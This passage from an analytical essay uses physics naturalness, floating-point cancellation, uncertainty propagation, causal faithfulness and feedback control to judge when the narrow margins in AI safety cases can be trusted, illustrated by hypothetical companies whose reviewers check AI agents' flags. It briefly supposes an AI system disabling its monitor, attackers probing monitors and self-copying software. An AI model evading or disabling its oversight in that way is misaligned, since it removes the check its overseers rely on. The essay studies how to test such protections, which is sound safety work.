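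However, decoupling still works for the Higgs boson. Once physicists put its measured mass into the Standard Model, they can predict collision outcomes without knowing anything about the Planck scale. Branahl (2024), in *Deriving Ontological Statements from the Unnatural Higgs Mass*, therefore distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. Weak autonomy means that physics at distant scales does not disturb a theory's predictions. Strong autonomy also requires the separate contributions from those scales to be modest, even if they would cancel. The Higgs mass violates only strong autonomy. Branahl also quotes Williams's admission that naturalness "goes beyond what is strictly licensed" by the structure of such theories.

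Profumo sees no grounds for applying Williams's expectation to either the cosmological constant or the amount of dark matter in the universe. The amount of dark matter depends on how the early universe evolved, and no decoupling result covers it. The argument from autonomy is therefore only as strong as the evidence that scales are separate in the case at hand.

No general theorem of this kind exists for safety cases. Some totals are stable because many small, unrelated causes average out. If each of Company B's 99,000 daily flags arose independently, the total would typically vary by about 300 from day to day (roughly the square root of 99,000), and a margin of 1,000 would almost always be enough. But agents that run on the same model share its faults, and an update to the model or the monitor can affect all of them at once, so a few changed lines of code might raise the total by several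 per cent. Unlike physics, a safety case also involves attackers, who will search for any small detail that lets a harmful action past the reviewers.

So a reviewer cannot presume that details will stay unimportant. The developer has to show that they will, for example with a design that halts the agents whenever the queue of unread flags is full. The staff then never fall behind by more flags than the queue can hold, whatever causes the flags.

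In another respect, sensitivity to details is more serious for safety than for physics. The number of flags at Company B changes, whereas the Higgs mass is sensitive to a change that, as Hossenfelder points out, cannot happen, because the parameters at high energies are fixed. She accepts that the sensitivity exists but sees no reason to think it makes the theory less likely to be true.

### One margin, two descriptions

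A large sensitivity is a reason for concern only if the large terms correspond to something real. Rosaler and Harlander argue that in the Higgs calculation they do not. Physicists can write the same theory with a lower cutoff and adjust the bare mass so that every prediction stays the same. With a low enough cutoff, there is no delicate cancellation. Because physicists can convert either description into the other without losing information, Rosaler and Harlander conclude that the cancellation is an artefact of convention.

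Rosaler offers a simpler example in an essay for Nautilus. One could calculate the distance between two New York museums by subtracting their distances from the Hollywood sign in Los Angeles. Two large numbers would nearly cancel, but nobody would look for a law of nature to explain the cancellation. Measuring from the middle of Central Park instead avoids the large numbers.

This reasoning would not work for a crystal, because physicists can measure the forces between neighbouring atoms directly. If two of those forces nearly cancelled, that would be a fact about the crystal. Physicists have never measured a bare mass directly and can only infer it from the observed mass. The reasoning also does not resolve every version of the Higgs problem. Wells distinguishes a cancellation between the bare mass and a cutoff, which may be an artefact, from a cancellation between the effects of real heavy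 particles, which no choice of convention could remove.

Profumo shows that the sensitivity can change greatly while the physics stays the same. In one theory, the dark-matter particle has a slightly heavier partner, and the amount of dark matter left today depends on the gap between their masses. If the input is the gap as a fraction of the lighter mass, the sensitivity is about 1.3 and the theory looks natural, but if the inputs are the two masses, the sensitivity is about 48. These figures imply a gap of about 3 per cent, so making the heavier particle 1 per cent heavier widens the gap by more than a third.

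Profumo argues that the number is therefore a product of the description, and that the objective part is the form of the map from inputs to result, meaning how steeply the result responds. He sorts theories of dark matter into three classes:

| Form of the map | Sensitivity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, such as xⁿ | n, wherever x lies; about 1 to 5 in practice | Axions |
| Single exponential, such as e⁻ˣ | x itself; about 15 to 50 in practice | A dark-matter particle with a slightly heavier partner |
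| Steeper than a single exponential | No fixed limit; often above 1,000 | Black holes from certain kinds of rapid expansion in the early universe |

Rewriting the inputs can change the number but cannot turn a power law into an exponential. This holds if the new inputs vary smoothly with the old ones and a small percentage change in one always means a finite, non-zero percentage change in the other. The mass gap breaks this condition as it approaches zero, because any change is then enormous as a percentage of the gap. Profumo sees a related defect in the figure of 10¹²⁰ for the cosmological constant, where the result is the tiny remainder left after the cancellation, so every change in the inputs looks huge by comparison.

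The margin of a safety case is also a remainder, and percentages of it can mislead in the same way. A margin that falls from 10 checks a day to 5 has halved, although the loss is only five checks. It is more useful for a reviewer to know how large a change in the inputs would bring the margin to zero, and whether such a change could happen. Neither depends on how anyone writes the sum, but a badly chosen description can hide both.

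Company A, for instance, has 1,200 checks a day against 200 flags. Suppose a script also opens and closes 98,800 routine alerts every day, and the managers count them on both sides. The company now reports 100,000 checks and 99,000 flags, the same as Company B. Its sensitivity to protection has risen from 1.2 to 100, but it is as safe as before because the script closes every alert it opens. The net description, which leaves out the alerts, is therefore better.

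Company B's managers could also use the net description, subtracting 98,800 from both sides to present the company as having 1,200 checks and 200 flags. But people at Company B do all 100,000 checks, and overestimating their speed by 1 per cent would eliminate the margin. The net description would put the loss at only 12 checks. Subtracting equal amounts from both sides is justified only if something guarantees that those amounts stay equal. Otherwise the inputs should be the gross quantities, which can change or turn out wrong separately. Rosaler and Harlander's contrast with the crystal suggests checking whether anyone can measure each term without deriving it from the other.

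### Where a safety case can get its probabilities

Once a developer has chosen the inputs in this way, the argument from probability may have firmer support than it does in fundamental physics. Hossenfelder accepts fine-tuning arguments when the distribution is known. For example, astronomers can reasonably say how unusual our solar system is because they have collected statistics on others. Companies can similarly collect statistics on their own forecasts.

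The statistics will not show that Company B's match is an improbable accident, because Wells requires that nothing steered the values towards the outcome, and Company B's managers hired reviewers to cover the flags. But the managers did not choose the error in their forecasts. Suppose they have predicted the daily number of flags for each of the past 50 weeks, and in 10 of those weeks the true number was more than 1,000 above the prediction. If the staff's capacity is certain, a reviewer can use this record, without having to imagine other universes, to estimate the chance of a shortfall next week at about one in five.

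Past errors are a guide to the next case only if it is similar to the earlier ones in the ways that matter. Fowlie cites a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti that makes this condition precise. If someone knows how often an outcome occurs in the long run, and has no reason to treat one trial differently from another, that frequency should be their probability for the next trial. A new model, a new task for the agents or an attacker who has studied the monitor would each be a reason to treat next week differently. Fifty weeks is also a small sample. The record has to contain the forecasts as the managers first made them, including those that turned out to be badly wrong.

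Bayesian comparison can also give reason to suspect that somebody adjusted the estimates. If candid estimates from many companies were spread evenly between a shortfall of 50 per cent and a surplus of 50 per cent, about 1 in 100 would show a surplus of less than 1 per cent. If the companies instead revised every failing estimate until it just passed, about 51 in 100 would. A surplus that small would therefore be about 50 times as likely with revised estimates as with candid ones. It would not prove that Company B revised its estimates, because a company that hires just enough people to cover its flags would honestly report the same small surplus. Dated drafts of the estimates would help to distinguish the two cases.

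A developer may compare the chance that an AI system tries to disable its monitor with the chance that the monitor stops it, even though neither event has ever occurred. Any probability then depends on a prior that somebody chose, as Hossenfelder argues about physics. The reviewer can still repeat the calculation with several priors, as Fowlie did with the Z boson. The choice of prior hardly matters if protection comes out several times larger than the threat under every reasonable prior, but a small change of prior can reverse the conclusion if the two nearly match.

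## How far can small errors move a conclusion that rests on cancellation?

Developers can only estimate protection and threat, so the margin in a safety case is the difference between two estimates. A reviewer who knows roughly how wrong each estimate might be can calculate the chance that the true margin is negative.

Let B stand for protection, A for threat and M for the margin, so that M = B − A. (The letters have nothing to do with Companies A and B.) If the estimate of B is wrong by ΔB and the estimate of A by ΔA, the margin is wrong by ΔB − ΔA. Dividing by M gives the error as a proportion of the margin:

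ΔM/M = [B/(B − A)] × ΔB/B − [A/(B − A)] × ΔA/A

The multipliers B/(B − A) and A/(B − A) are the margin's sensitivities to protection and to threat.

Suppose two more companies promise that a person will check every flag the same day. The larger one estimates that its staff can check 100 thousand flags a day and that its agents set off 95 thousand. The smaller one estimates 10 thousand checks and 5 thousand flags. Both margins are 5 thousand, but the multipliers (each estimate divided by the margin) are 20 for checks and 19 for flags at the larger company, and 2 and 1 at the smaller. If true capacity is 5 per cent below the estimate, the larger company loses its whole margin and the smaller company loses a tenth.

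### Catastrophic cancellation

Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so programmers meet the same problem, which they call catastrophic cancellation, when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers. *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Goldberg, 1991) gives an example that keeps three digits at each step. The quadratic formula contains the expression b² − 4ac, and for b = 3.34, a = 1.22 and c = 2.28 its exact value is 0.0292. But b² rounds to 11.2 and 4ac to 11.1, so the computed difference is 0.1, more than three times the true value. The subtraction itself is exact, and all of the error comes from rounding b² and 4ac beforehand.

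*Problems and conditioning*, a textbook chapter on numerical computing, measures this effect with the condition number, |x f′(x)/f(x)|, which is the same quantity as the Barbieri-Giudice measure. As a rule of thumb, a calculation loses one decimal digit of accuracy when the condition number is 10, and two when it is 100. With the larger company's multiplier of 20, the loss is slightly more than one digit, so if the estimates are accurate to two digits, the margin has less than one reliable digit.

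Goldberg calls a cancellation benign if the two numbers are exact, because then the subtraction has no earlier errors to expose. A programmer can also sometimes rearrange a formula to avoid the subtraction. The larger company's managers could similarly avoid it by measuring spare capacity directly, for example by timing how long the reviewers sit idle after clearing the day's flags. A 10 per cent error in that measurement would change the estimated margin by 500 checks, whereas a 10 per cent error in total capacity would change it by 10,000. But idle time only measures the margin on past days.

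### From errors to a probability

Suppose each of the larger company's estimates has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 thousand, or about 5 per cent. (In a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, about two-thirds of errors are smaller than one standard deviation.) If the two errors are independent, they sometimes offset each other, and it is their squares that add:

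σ_M² = σ_B² + σ_A² = 5² + 5² = 50

The standard error of the margin is therefore about 7.1 thousand, so the estimated margin of 5 thousand is only 0.71 standard errors above zero. If the managers know nothing else about the margin, there is about a 24 per cent chance that the true margin is negative. Metrologists call the general rule behind this calculation the law of propagation of uncertainty (JCGM 2023, an international guide to measurement).

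At the smaller company, errors of 5 per cent amount to 500 checks and 250 flags. The standard error of the margin is then 560, so the estimated margin is 8.9 standard errors above zero. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that the true margin is negative is about 2 in 10¹⁹. The two companies report the same margin and their estimates are about equally accurate, but only the smaller company can be confident that its staff will keep up.

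Structural engineers do this calculation with a structure's strength as the protection and its load as the threat. *Reliability Analysis Principles*, part of a model code from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, treats both as random variables and uses a "reliability index" as the standard measure of safety. If both are normally distributed, the index is the average margin (strength minus load) divided by the margin's standard deviation. On this index, the larger company would score 0.71 and the smaller 8.9.

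### Errors that cancel

The errors in the two estimates may also be related. A faulty log that counts some flags twice, for instance, could inflate both the number of flags and the number that the staff appear to check. If ρ is the correlation between the errors, the formula becomes

σ_M² = σ_B² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Bσ_A

For the larger company, this gives:

| Correlation between the errors | Standard error of the margin (thousands) | Chance of a negative margin |
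|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10 | 31% |
| 0 | 7.1 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.3% |
| 0.95 | 1.6 | 0.08% |

At a correlation of 0.95, neither estimate is more accurate than before, but most of the error cancels in the subtraction. The chance of a negative margin depends heavily on the exact correlation, and is sixteen times higher at 0.9 than at 0.95. For the smaller company, the correlation hardly matters, because even at −1, the worst case, the chance of a negative margin is less than 1 in 10 billion.

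In 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile got past the Patriot missile defences at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, traces part of the failure to errors that had stopped cancelling. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer converted the count to seconds using a stored value for 0.1 that was about 0.0001 per cent too small. After 100 hours, the converted time was off by 0.34 seconds. But the software needed only the time between two radar pulses to track a missile, so the error cancelled as long as both pulse times contained it.

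Programmers later wrote a more accurate conversion but did not insert it everywhere it was needed. The software then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the full error of 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. Skeel adds that there were serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so correct arithmetic might not have saved the barracks.

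A company can make the same mistake by improving only one of its estimates. Suppose the larger company's errors have a correlation of 0.95, and the managers replace their estimate of capacity with an exact count but keep their old estimate of flags. The standard error of the margin rises from 1.6 to 5 thousand, because an error in capacity no longer offsets the error in flags. To avoid this, the managers would have to use the error they found in the capacity estimate to correct the estimate of flags.

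Someone who does not know the correlation can assume the worst case. American nuclear weapons laboratories do roughly this with quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). Eardley (2005) explains that they need such a method because the moratorium on nuclear tests prevents them from checking a warhead directly. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* (2009) gives the example of a warhead whose first stage must release enough energy to set off the second. The margin M is the gap between the estimated energy and the estimated minimum, and U is the plain sum of the uncertainties in those two estimates. The laboratories want M/U to be well above 1.

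The formula gives a plain sum when the correlation is −1. The smaller company passes this test easily, with a ratio of 6.7, and the larger company fails, with a ratio of 0.5. The larger company would fail even if the true correlation between its errors were 0.95, so the test sometimes rejects a sound argument.

### A margin that shrinks

Even a perfectly accurate margin can go out of date. Suppose the larger company's flags increase by 2 per cent a quarter and its capacity by 1 per cent. The margin reaches zero when 95 × 1.02ⁿ = 100 × 1.01ⁿ, which gives

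n = ln(100/95) / ln(1.02/1.01) ≈ 5.2 quarters

At the same growth rates, the smaller company's margin would last about 70 quarters, or more than 17 years. The larger company's chance of a negative margin rises as follows if the errors in its estimates stay the same size:

| Quarters from now | Margin (thousands) | Chance of a negative margin, independent errors | Chance of a negative margin, correlation 0.95 |
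|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 24% | 0.08% |
| 1 | 4.1 | 28% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 3.2 | 33% | 2% |
| 3 | 2.2 | 38% | 8% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 43% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 49% | 45% |

Correlated errors make the estimate of the margin more precise, but they don't prevent the margin from shrinking. After three quarters, the chance in the last column has risen a hundredfold.

Physical constants do not drift in this way, but warheads age, so the weapons laboratories have to repeat their calculations. The National Academies consider M/U most useful for following changes over time. For example, designers can calculate how the ratio falls as the gas in a warhead's gas bottle ages, and use the result to decide when to replace the bottle. The larger company could similarly plan to hire reviewers before its margin falls below two standard errors. With a correlation of 0.95, the margin would fall below that level just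 after the second quarter.

### Sensitivity near zero

The multiplier B/(B − A) grows without limit as the threat A approaches the protection B, and Profumo sees this as the defect in the figure of 10¹²⁰ for the cosmological constant. *Problems and conditioning* gives the absolute condition number as |f′(x)|, which is 1 for a subtraction, however small the margin.

By contrast, *Quantified naturalness from Bayesian statistics* treats the growth in sensitivity as correct, because the sensitivity increases in step with the precision that the cancellation requires. Physicists want to know that precision when they ask how exactly a parameter had to be set.

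A safety decision depends mainly on whether the margin is positive, which cannot be determined from sensitivity alone. A theatre with 100 seats that has sold 99 tickets has a sensitivity of 100, yet everyone with a ticket will get a seat. Conversely, the smaller company's multipliers are only 2 and 1, but if its estimates had errors of 60 per cent instead of 5, its chance of a negative margin would be 23 per cent, about the same as the larger company's.

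Dividing the margin by its standard error takes both sensitivity and accuracy into account. If the errors are independent,

M/σ_M = 1 / √[(s_B r_B)² + (s_A r_A)²]

where s_B and s_A are the two sensitivities and r_B and r_A are the relative errors. At the larger company each sensitivity multiplied by its relative error is 1 (20 × 5 per cent, and 19 × 5.3 per cent), so the ratio is 1/√2, or 0.71. Measuring both terms ten times more accurately would raise the ratio to 7.1 without changing the sensitivities at all. The ratio also avoids Profumo's objection. As the margin approaches zero, the sensitivities become infinite, but the ratio falls smoothly to zero, where the true margin is as likely to be negative as positive.

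In *Naturalness and Fisher Information*, Halverson, Harvey and Nee (2026) propose a measure of fine-tuning based on Fisher information, which describes how much observations reveal about a theory's parameters. Observations can reveal a lot because large terms in the theory nearly cancel, or because experimenters have measured the result very precisely. They remove the effect of precision, since a theory should not become more fine-tuned when someone builds a better detector. A safety reviewer should keep that effect, because more accurate estimates can make a narrow margin more trustworthy.

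### What the ratio leaves out

A 24 per cent chance of a negative margin could mean that flags outnumber checks on about one day in four, and the staff might clear the backlog on quieter days. It could also mean that the managers may have misjudged the averages, and there is a 24 per cent chance that the backlog will grow indefinitely. The National Academies illustrate this difference with two sets of devices. If each device independently has a 90 per cent chance of working, using two raises the chance that at least one works to 99 per cent. If instead there is a 90 per cent chance that they all work and a 10 per cent chance that none does, a second device adds nothing.

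The ratio of margin to uncertainty also doesn't measure how bad a failure would be. Broccardo and Royset point out that two structures with the same probability of failure can fail in different ways and with different severity. A margin of 50 thousand with a standard error of 50 thousand is as likely to be negative as a margin of 5 thousand with a standard error of 5 thousand, but the typical shortfall is ten times larger. People using the ratio need to agree on what "uncertainty" means. The National Academies found that the weapons laboratories had no common rule on whether it meant one standard deviation or two. If the errors are normal, a margin of twice its uncertainty has a 2.3 per cent chance of being negative under the first definition and a 0.003 per cent chance under the second.

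A standard error also covers only the errors that somebody thought to include. JCSS's *Reliability* requires engineers to allow for uncertainty about the model itself when they calculate a probability of failure, but such uncertainty is hard to quantify. The weapons laboratories' computer codes represent some physical processes crudely and omit others. According to the National Academies, judging how accurately a simulation will predict an untried experiment depends heavily on expert opinion. The whole argument may also be wrong, and no calculation within it can include that possibility.

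*Not Normal* (Bailey 2016) describes an error that physicists measuring the Z boson's mass at the LEP collider missed for five years. Electric current leaking from a nearby railway flowed through the collider's vacuum pipe and disturbed its magnetic field. Bailey notes that an error smaller than the expected uncertainty will probably go unnoticed. If the larger company had overestimated its capacity by 3 thousand, 60 per cent of the margin would be gone, but an ordinary check might not reveal the error because the stated standard error is 5 thousand.

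The correlation between errors is usually uncertain too. Suppose the larger company has compared its estimates with the true figures for 50 weeks and found a correlation of 0.95 between the errors. With so few weeks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.91 to 0.97. The chance of a negative margin could then be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.8 per cent.

All these probabilities assume that the errors follow a normal distribution, in which very large errors almost never happen. Bailey collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields, and compared measurements of the same quantity in pairs. If the errors were normal and the stated uncertainties correct, the two measurements would differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty in only about 6 pairs in 10 million. They differed by that much in 2 per cent of pairs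 in medicine, in 12 per cent where laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected answer, and in 6 per cent even where national laboratories compared important measurement standards.

The differences fit a Student t distribution, which has a peak like the normal distribution's but makes large errors much more common. How common depends on a number called ν, with lower values meaning more large errors. Bailey found values of about 2 to 3. Earlier, Hanson (2007), in *Lessons about likelihood functions from nuclear physics*, had arrived at 2.6 ± 0.9 from 99 measurements of the lifetimes of five particles. Companies' estimates of flags and checks may be better or worse than scientists' measurements, but if their errors follow a Student t distribution with ν = 2, the chances of a negative margin change considerably:

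| | Margin divided by standard error | Chance with normal errors | Chance with Student t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger company, independent errors | 0.71 | 24% | 28% |
| Larger company, correlation 0.95 | 3.2 | 0.08% | 4.4% |
| Smaller company, independent errors | 8.9 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷% | 0.6% |

The larger company's chance of a negative margin hardly changes if its errors are independent, because even an ordinary error is enough to eliminate its margin. If its errors are correlated, the chance is more than fifty times higher than under a normal distribution. The smaller company is still the safest of the three cases, but its risk is no longer negligible. Widening its margin would reduce that risk only slowly, because with Student t errors of this kind, doubling the ratio of margin to standard error cuts the chance of a negative margin only to about a quarter.

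## When do large opposing effects cancel for a reason?

Statisticians who infer causes from data have their own rule against cancellation, called faithfulness. They assume that when one thing affects another by several routes, the effects do not cancel exactly. Critics have collected cases in which effects consistently cancel, which help distinguish balances that will last from those that may not.

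### Faithfulness

*When Dependence Disappears* (2026) retells a standard example that Germund Hesslow published in 1976. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot. Pregnancy can cause it too, and the pill prevents pregnancy, so the pill raises a woman's risk directly and lowers it indirectly. Call the pill X₁, pregnancy X₂ and thrombosis X₃. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, give the formula for how strongly the first and last of three such variables vary together:

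cov(X₁, X₃) = a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃

Here a₁₃ is the pill's direct effect on thrombosis, a₁₂ is its effect on pregnancy, and a₂₃ is the effect of pregnancy on thrombosis. Suppose, with invented figures, that the pill directly adds 3 cases of thrombosis per 10,000 women and lowers the chance of pregnancy by 30 percentage points, and that pregnancy adds 10 cases per 10,000. The sum is 3 − 0.3 × 10 = 0. Women on the pill would get thrombosis exactly as often as other women, although the pill affects their risk in two ways.

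This matters because many computer programs search for causes by checking which variables are unrelated in the data. A program that assumes faithfulness would conclude that the pill has no effect on thrombosis. Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, points out that the same data perfectly fit a structure with no cancellation, in which the outer two variables are separate causes of the middle one. In Hesslow's example, the program would therefore conclude that thrombosis causes pregnancy. Nobody would believe that, but a similar mistake might go unnoticed in a less familiar subject.

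The usual defence of faithfulness is geometrical. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines treated each possible combination of effect strengths as a point in a space. The points where the effects cancel exactly, a₁₃ = −a₁₂a₂₃, form a surface, which has no volume (in mathematical terms, it has measure zero). Weinberger compares this to throwing an infinitely thin dart at a board and hoping to hit an infinitely thin line. The probability of a hit also depends on how the player throws, but it is zero for almost any smooth spread of throws.

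Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, replies that fractions also have measure zero among the real numbers, yet people use them every day, because "we don't encounter numbers by randomly drawing them from the number line". We don't encounter causal systems at random either. The systems that scientists choose to study, and that survive long enough to be studied, often have effects that cancel.

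### Planners, survivors and trial and error

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and the economist Kevin Hoover argued that cancellation is likely whenever somebody wants it. In an example from Daniel Steel that Weinberger discusses, a city improves its roads, so people drive faster, which would increase deaths. To prevent this, the city hires police to enforce the speed limit, but it can afford only enough of them to bring deaths back to the old level. Road quality and deaths then look unrelated. Anyone who designs an AI system's incentives to balance makes cancellation more likely in the same way. Steel adds that, besides wanting a balance, the city must be able to influence the effects, and other factors must not keep disturbing the balance.

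Evolution can produce a balance without a planner, as in Andersen's example of the sea slug. Slugs on reefs, where the water's salinity is nearly constant, cope with small changes by exchanging salt and water with the sea. This method fails in very salty or very fresh water. Slugs in estuaries, where salinity can swing widely between tides, can also seal off their outer body wall, and two kinds of ion pump in their muscle cells work together to keep the salt balance steady. Over the range of salinity in which these slugs live, their internal salinity is unrelated to that of the water, even though the water's salinity affects it in several ways.

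Weinberger argues that if two effects match and the match is no coincidence, something outside them must connect them. When a city improves its roads, its planners may know how dangerous faster driving is and hire police accordingly, or they may see deaths rise and keep hiring police until deaths fall again. Sweating offsets the heat of running because ancestors whose sweating did not match their body heat died, and scientists see only the descendants of the survivors.

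Each of these histories explains a match, but they lead to different expectations about the future. If the planners hired once, based on a forecast, deaths will rise when traffic grows. Past survival gives little reason to expect sweating to work in a climate hotter than any ancestor faced. The city that hires by trial and error will correct a new rise in deaths, as long as it keeps counting them. A selection effect could also mislead readers of safety cases. If developers publish only the cases that come out positive, every published margin will be positive, including those that will disappear next quarter.

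### The thermostat

A heated house can hold its temperature in two ways that look the same from indoors. Shalizi (2021), in *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference*, describes a house whose owner measures the temperature outside and sets the heating or cooling by a formula. If X is the outdoor temperature and C is the amount of cooling (negative in winter), then

C = a + bX and indoor temperature = X − C

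apart from random errors. The indoor temperature is therefore (1 − b)X − a, which stays constant only if b is exactly 1. At b = 0.9, a night 10 degrees colder makes the house 1 degree colder. Even at b = 0.999, Shalizi notes, the cancellation is no longer exact.

Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulates a controller that measures the quantity it has to hold steady. In terms of a house, the rule is

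rate of change of heating = k × (target − indoor temperature)

The heating keeps changing until the house reaches the target, so the house ends up at the target whatever the value of k. That value determines only the speed: the house settles in a time of about 1/k. Kennaway let an outside disturbance, which plays the part of the weather, vary at random for 1,000 seconds with k = 100, and recorded these correlations:

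| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Heating and indoor temperature | Yes | 0.002 |
| Weather and indoor temperature | Yes | 0.043 |
| Heating and weather | No | −0.999 |

In a run of this length, correlations below about 0.05 are indistinguishable from zero. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that the heating doesn't warm the house, and switch it off to save fuel. This kind of faithfulness violation is robust, because small changes to k don't change the pattern. Kennaway argues that it follows from the purpose of a control system, which is to hold something constant while other things disturb it.

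### Many terms

Near-cancellations can also be common without any planner or controller. Uhler and colleagues generated random networks of ten variables, each with about two neighbours on average, and drew each effect's strength uniformly from between −1 and 1. They looked for correlations that should have differed from zero but fell below a threshold. Almost every network contained at least one at a threshold of 0.1, about 90 per cent did at 0.01, and about 70 per cent did at 0.001.

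One reason is that there are so many correlations that could be near zero. Ten variables make 45 pairs, and a statistician can examine each pair while holding constant any of 256 selections of the other eight variables, which gives 11,520 correlations. A network counts if even one of them is near zero. Some near-zero values come from one weak effect rather than from cancellation, so Uhler and colleagues repeated the simulation without weak effects. Near-zero values became much rarer in networks with only one path between any two variables. They stayed about as common in networks where one variable affects another through many intermediate ones, because effects along many paths can cancel in many ways. For ten variables and a threshold of 0.01, their formulas imply that at least 9 per cent of the single-path networks count, and more than 99.9 per cent of the others.

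These figures are about a near-cancellation somewhere in the network, but a safety case usually depends on one particular total, where adding terms makes much less difference. If two numbers are chosen at random between −1 and 1, the chance that they cancel to within 1 per cent of their combined size is about 1 in 100. With a hundred numbers, it is about 7 in 100. So a developer can't explain a narrow margin just by saying that many factors are involved.

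Bousso and Polchinski (2000), in *Quantization of Four-form Fluxes and Dynamical Neutralization of the Cosmological Constant*, used the number of combinations to attack the worst fine-tuning problem in physics. String theory allows for fields called fluxes, which fill space with a constant energy and can change only in whole steps. The cosmological constant is then

λ = λ_bare + ½(n₁²q₁² + n₂²q₂² + …)

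where each n is a whole number and each q is the size of one flux's step. If λ_bare is large and negative, the fluxes have to cancel it to within 10⁻¹²⁰ in Planck units. The steps of a single flux are far too coarse for this. With a hundred fluxes, however, there are so many combinations that some should come close enough, even if each q is as large as 10⁻¹·⁶, or about 0.025. For a given set of steps, a larger λ_bare even makes the task easier, because more combinations then fall near the required total.

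So a nearly perfect cancellation can exist without anyone setting the inputs precisely, but nothing keeps the universe in the combination of fluxes that produces it. If one flux goes from zero to one, λ changes by ½q², about 0.0003, which is more than a hundred orders of magnitude larger than the observed value. To explain why people observe a small constant, Bousso and Polchinski used Weinberg's argument that galaxies form only in regions that have one. They also treated the shape of the hidden dimensions as fixed, and the review *Dynamics of dark energy* notes that their work left open what would stabilise it.

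*When Dependence Disappears* describes how an effect can also nearly cancel by changing direction over time. In its toy example, predators hold back the growth of their prey in one phase of an ecosystem and have the opposite effect in another. If the phases last equally long, the average effect is about zero. According to the paper, this needs no fine-tuning, but that is only partly convincing because the cancellation depends on the phases being equally long. With a split of 60 to 40, a fifth of the effect would remain. An average can also hide danger, since a company whose checks keep pace with its flags over a year may still fall behind every December.

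### The Earth's energy budget

The Earth absorbs energy as sunlight and loses it as infrared radiation. NASA's *State of CERES* (2026) reports satellite measurements of both, in watts per square metre:

| | Absorbed | Emitted | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2000 to February 2010 | 240.73 | 240.20 | 0.53 |
| March 2016 to February 2026 | 242.12 | 240.87 | 1.25 |
| Change | +1.39 | +0.67 | +0.72 |

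In the later decade, the two flows cancelled to about half a per cent, and the sensitivity of the imbalance to absorbed sunlight was 194. The flows match because warm objects radiate more than cool ones, though a physicist who knew nothing about the planet would find so high a sensitivity suspicious. The power a simple body radiates grows with the fourth power of its temperature. Such a body emits 240.87 watts per square metre at about 255 kelvin (−18 °C), which is the Earth's temperature as seen from space, and warming it by one degree adds about 3.8 watts. If the Earth behaved this simply and absorbed 1 per cent more sunlight, it would warm by about 0.6 degrees and then emit 1 per cent more. The Earth's emission actually rises less with each degree, partly because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, so the planet has to warm further to restore the balance.

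The small imbalance warms the planet. Over the whole surface, 1.25 watts per square metre comes to about 640 terawatts, roughly thirty times the rate at which people use energy. About nine-tenths of the heat goes into the oceans. Carbon Brief's *How a record-high ‘energy imbalance’ is driving global warming* gives an average of 1.12 watts per square metre for 2013–25, up from 0.79 for 2006–18. A 1 per cent error in the satellite measurement of either flow would be almost twice the imbalance, so subtracting one measurement from the other would not be accurate enough. NASA therefore sets the level of its series using measurements of the heat entering the oceans.

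Between the two decades, emission rose by about half as much as absorption. That rise understates how strongly emission responds to warming, because greenhouse gases were reducing emission at the same time. Some of the extra absorption also came from warming itself, which melts sea ice that would have reflected sunlight. The feedback is also slow because the deep ocean takes centuries to warm, although surface water warms within years.

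The feedback restores the balance between the two flows by letting the temperature rise, and the temperature is what people care about. The sensitivity was higher in the earlier decade, at 454, when the planet was closer to balance and warming more slowly, so it isn't a guide to the danger either. A closer cancellation is safer for the climate, whereas the reviewers in a company need protection to stay well above the threat.

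### Cancellation by subtraction

Engineers describe a machine partly by its poles, the rates at which disturbances inside it grow or fade. With a pole at −2, a disturbance fades as e^(−2t), where t is the time in seconds. With a pole at 1.01 it grows as e^(1.01t), and the machine is unstable. A designer might try to remove the growth by filtering every command before it reaches the machine. The filter has a zero, a factor meant to cancel the pole. Suppose the designer measured the pole as 1 and put the zero there. The filter and machine together respond to a command as

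(s − 1)/(s − 1.01) = 1 + 0.01/(s − 1.01)

where s is the variable engineers use for such formulas. The 1 on the right means that the command passes through unchanged, as the designer intended. The other term is left over because the measurement was wrong by 1 per cent. After one brief command of unit size, the leftover is 0.01e^(1.01t). That is 0.03 after one second, 1.6 after five and about 243 after ten.

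A perfect measurement would remove this leftover, but the machine would still be dangerous. The filter acts only on commands, so a knock to the machine itself grows at the full rate. A knock of one millionth of a unit would reach 0.02 after ten seconds and nearly 600 after twenty.

Feedback avoids both problems. If a controller measures the machine's output and applies an opposing input three times as large, the pole moves from 1.01 to 1.01 − 3 = −1.99, and every disturbance dies away. The designer's error changes the pole only from −2 to −1.99.

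| Size of the unwanted motion after ten seconds | True pole 1 | True pole 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, after a command of size 1 | 0 | 243 |
| Filter, after a knock of size 1 | 22,026 | 24,343 |
| Feedback, after a knock of size 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

Any push more than 1.01 times as strong as the output would also stabilise the machine if it came without delay. If the controller reacted more than about a second late, no push of any strength would work. Like Shalizi's formula for heating a house, the filter uses no measurement of the result. An error in the formula does limited harm because a house does not amplify it. A safety plan that sets in advance its response to a self-reinforcing threat, such as software that copies itself, is closer to the unstable machine.

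### Pushing one of the terms

These cases all suggest testing for a protecting mechanism by changing one of the large terms and checking whether the other changes to offset it, how fast, and over what range.

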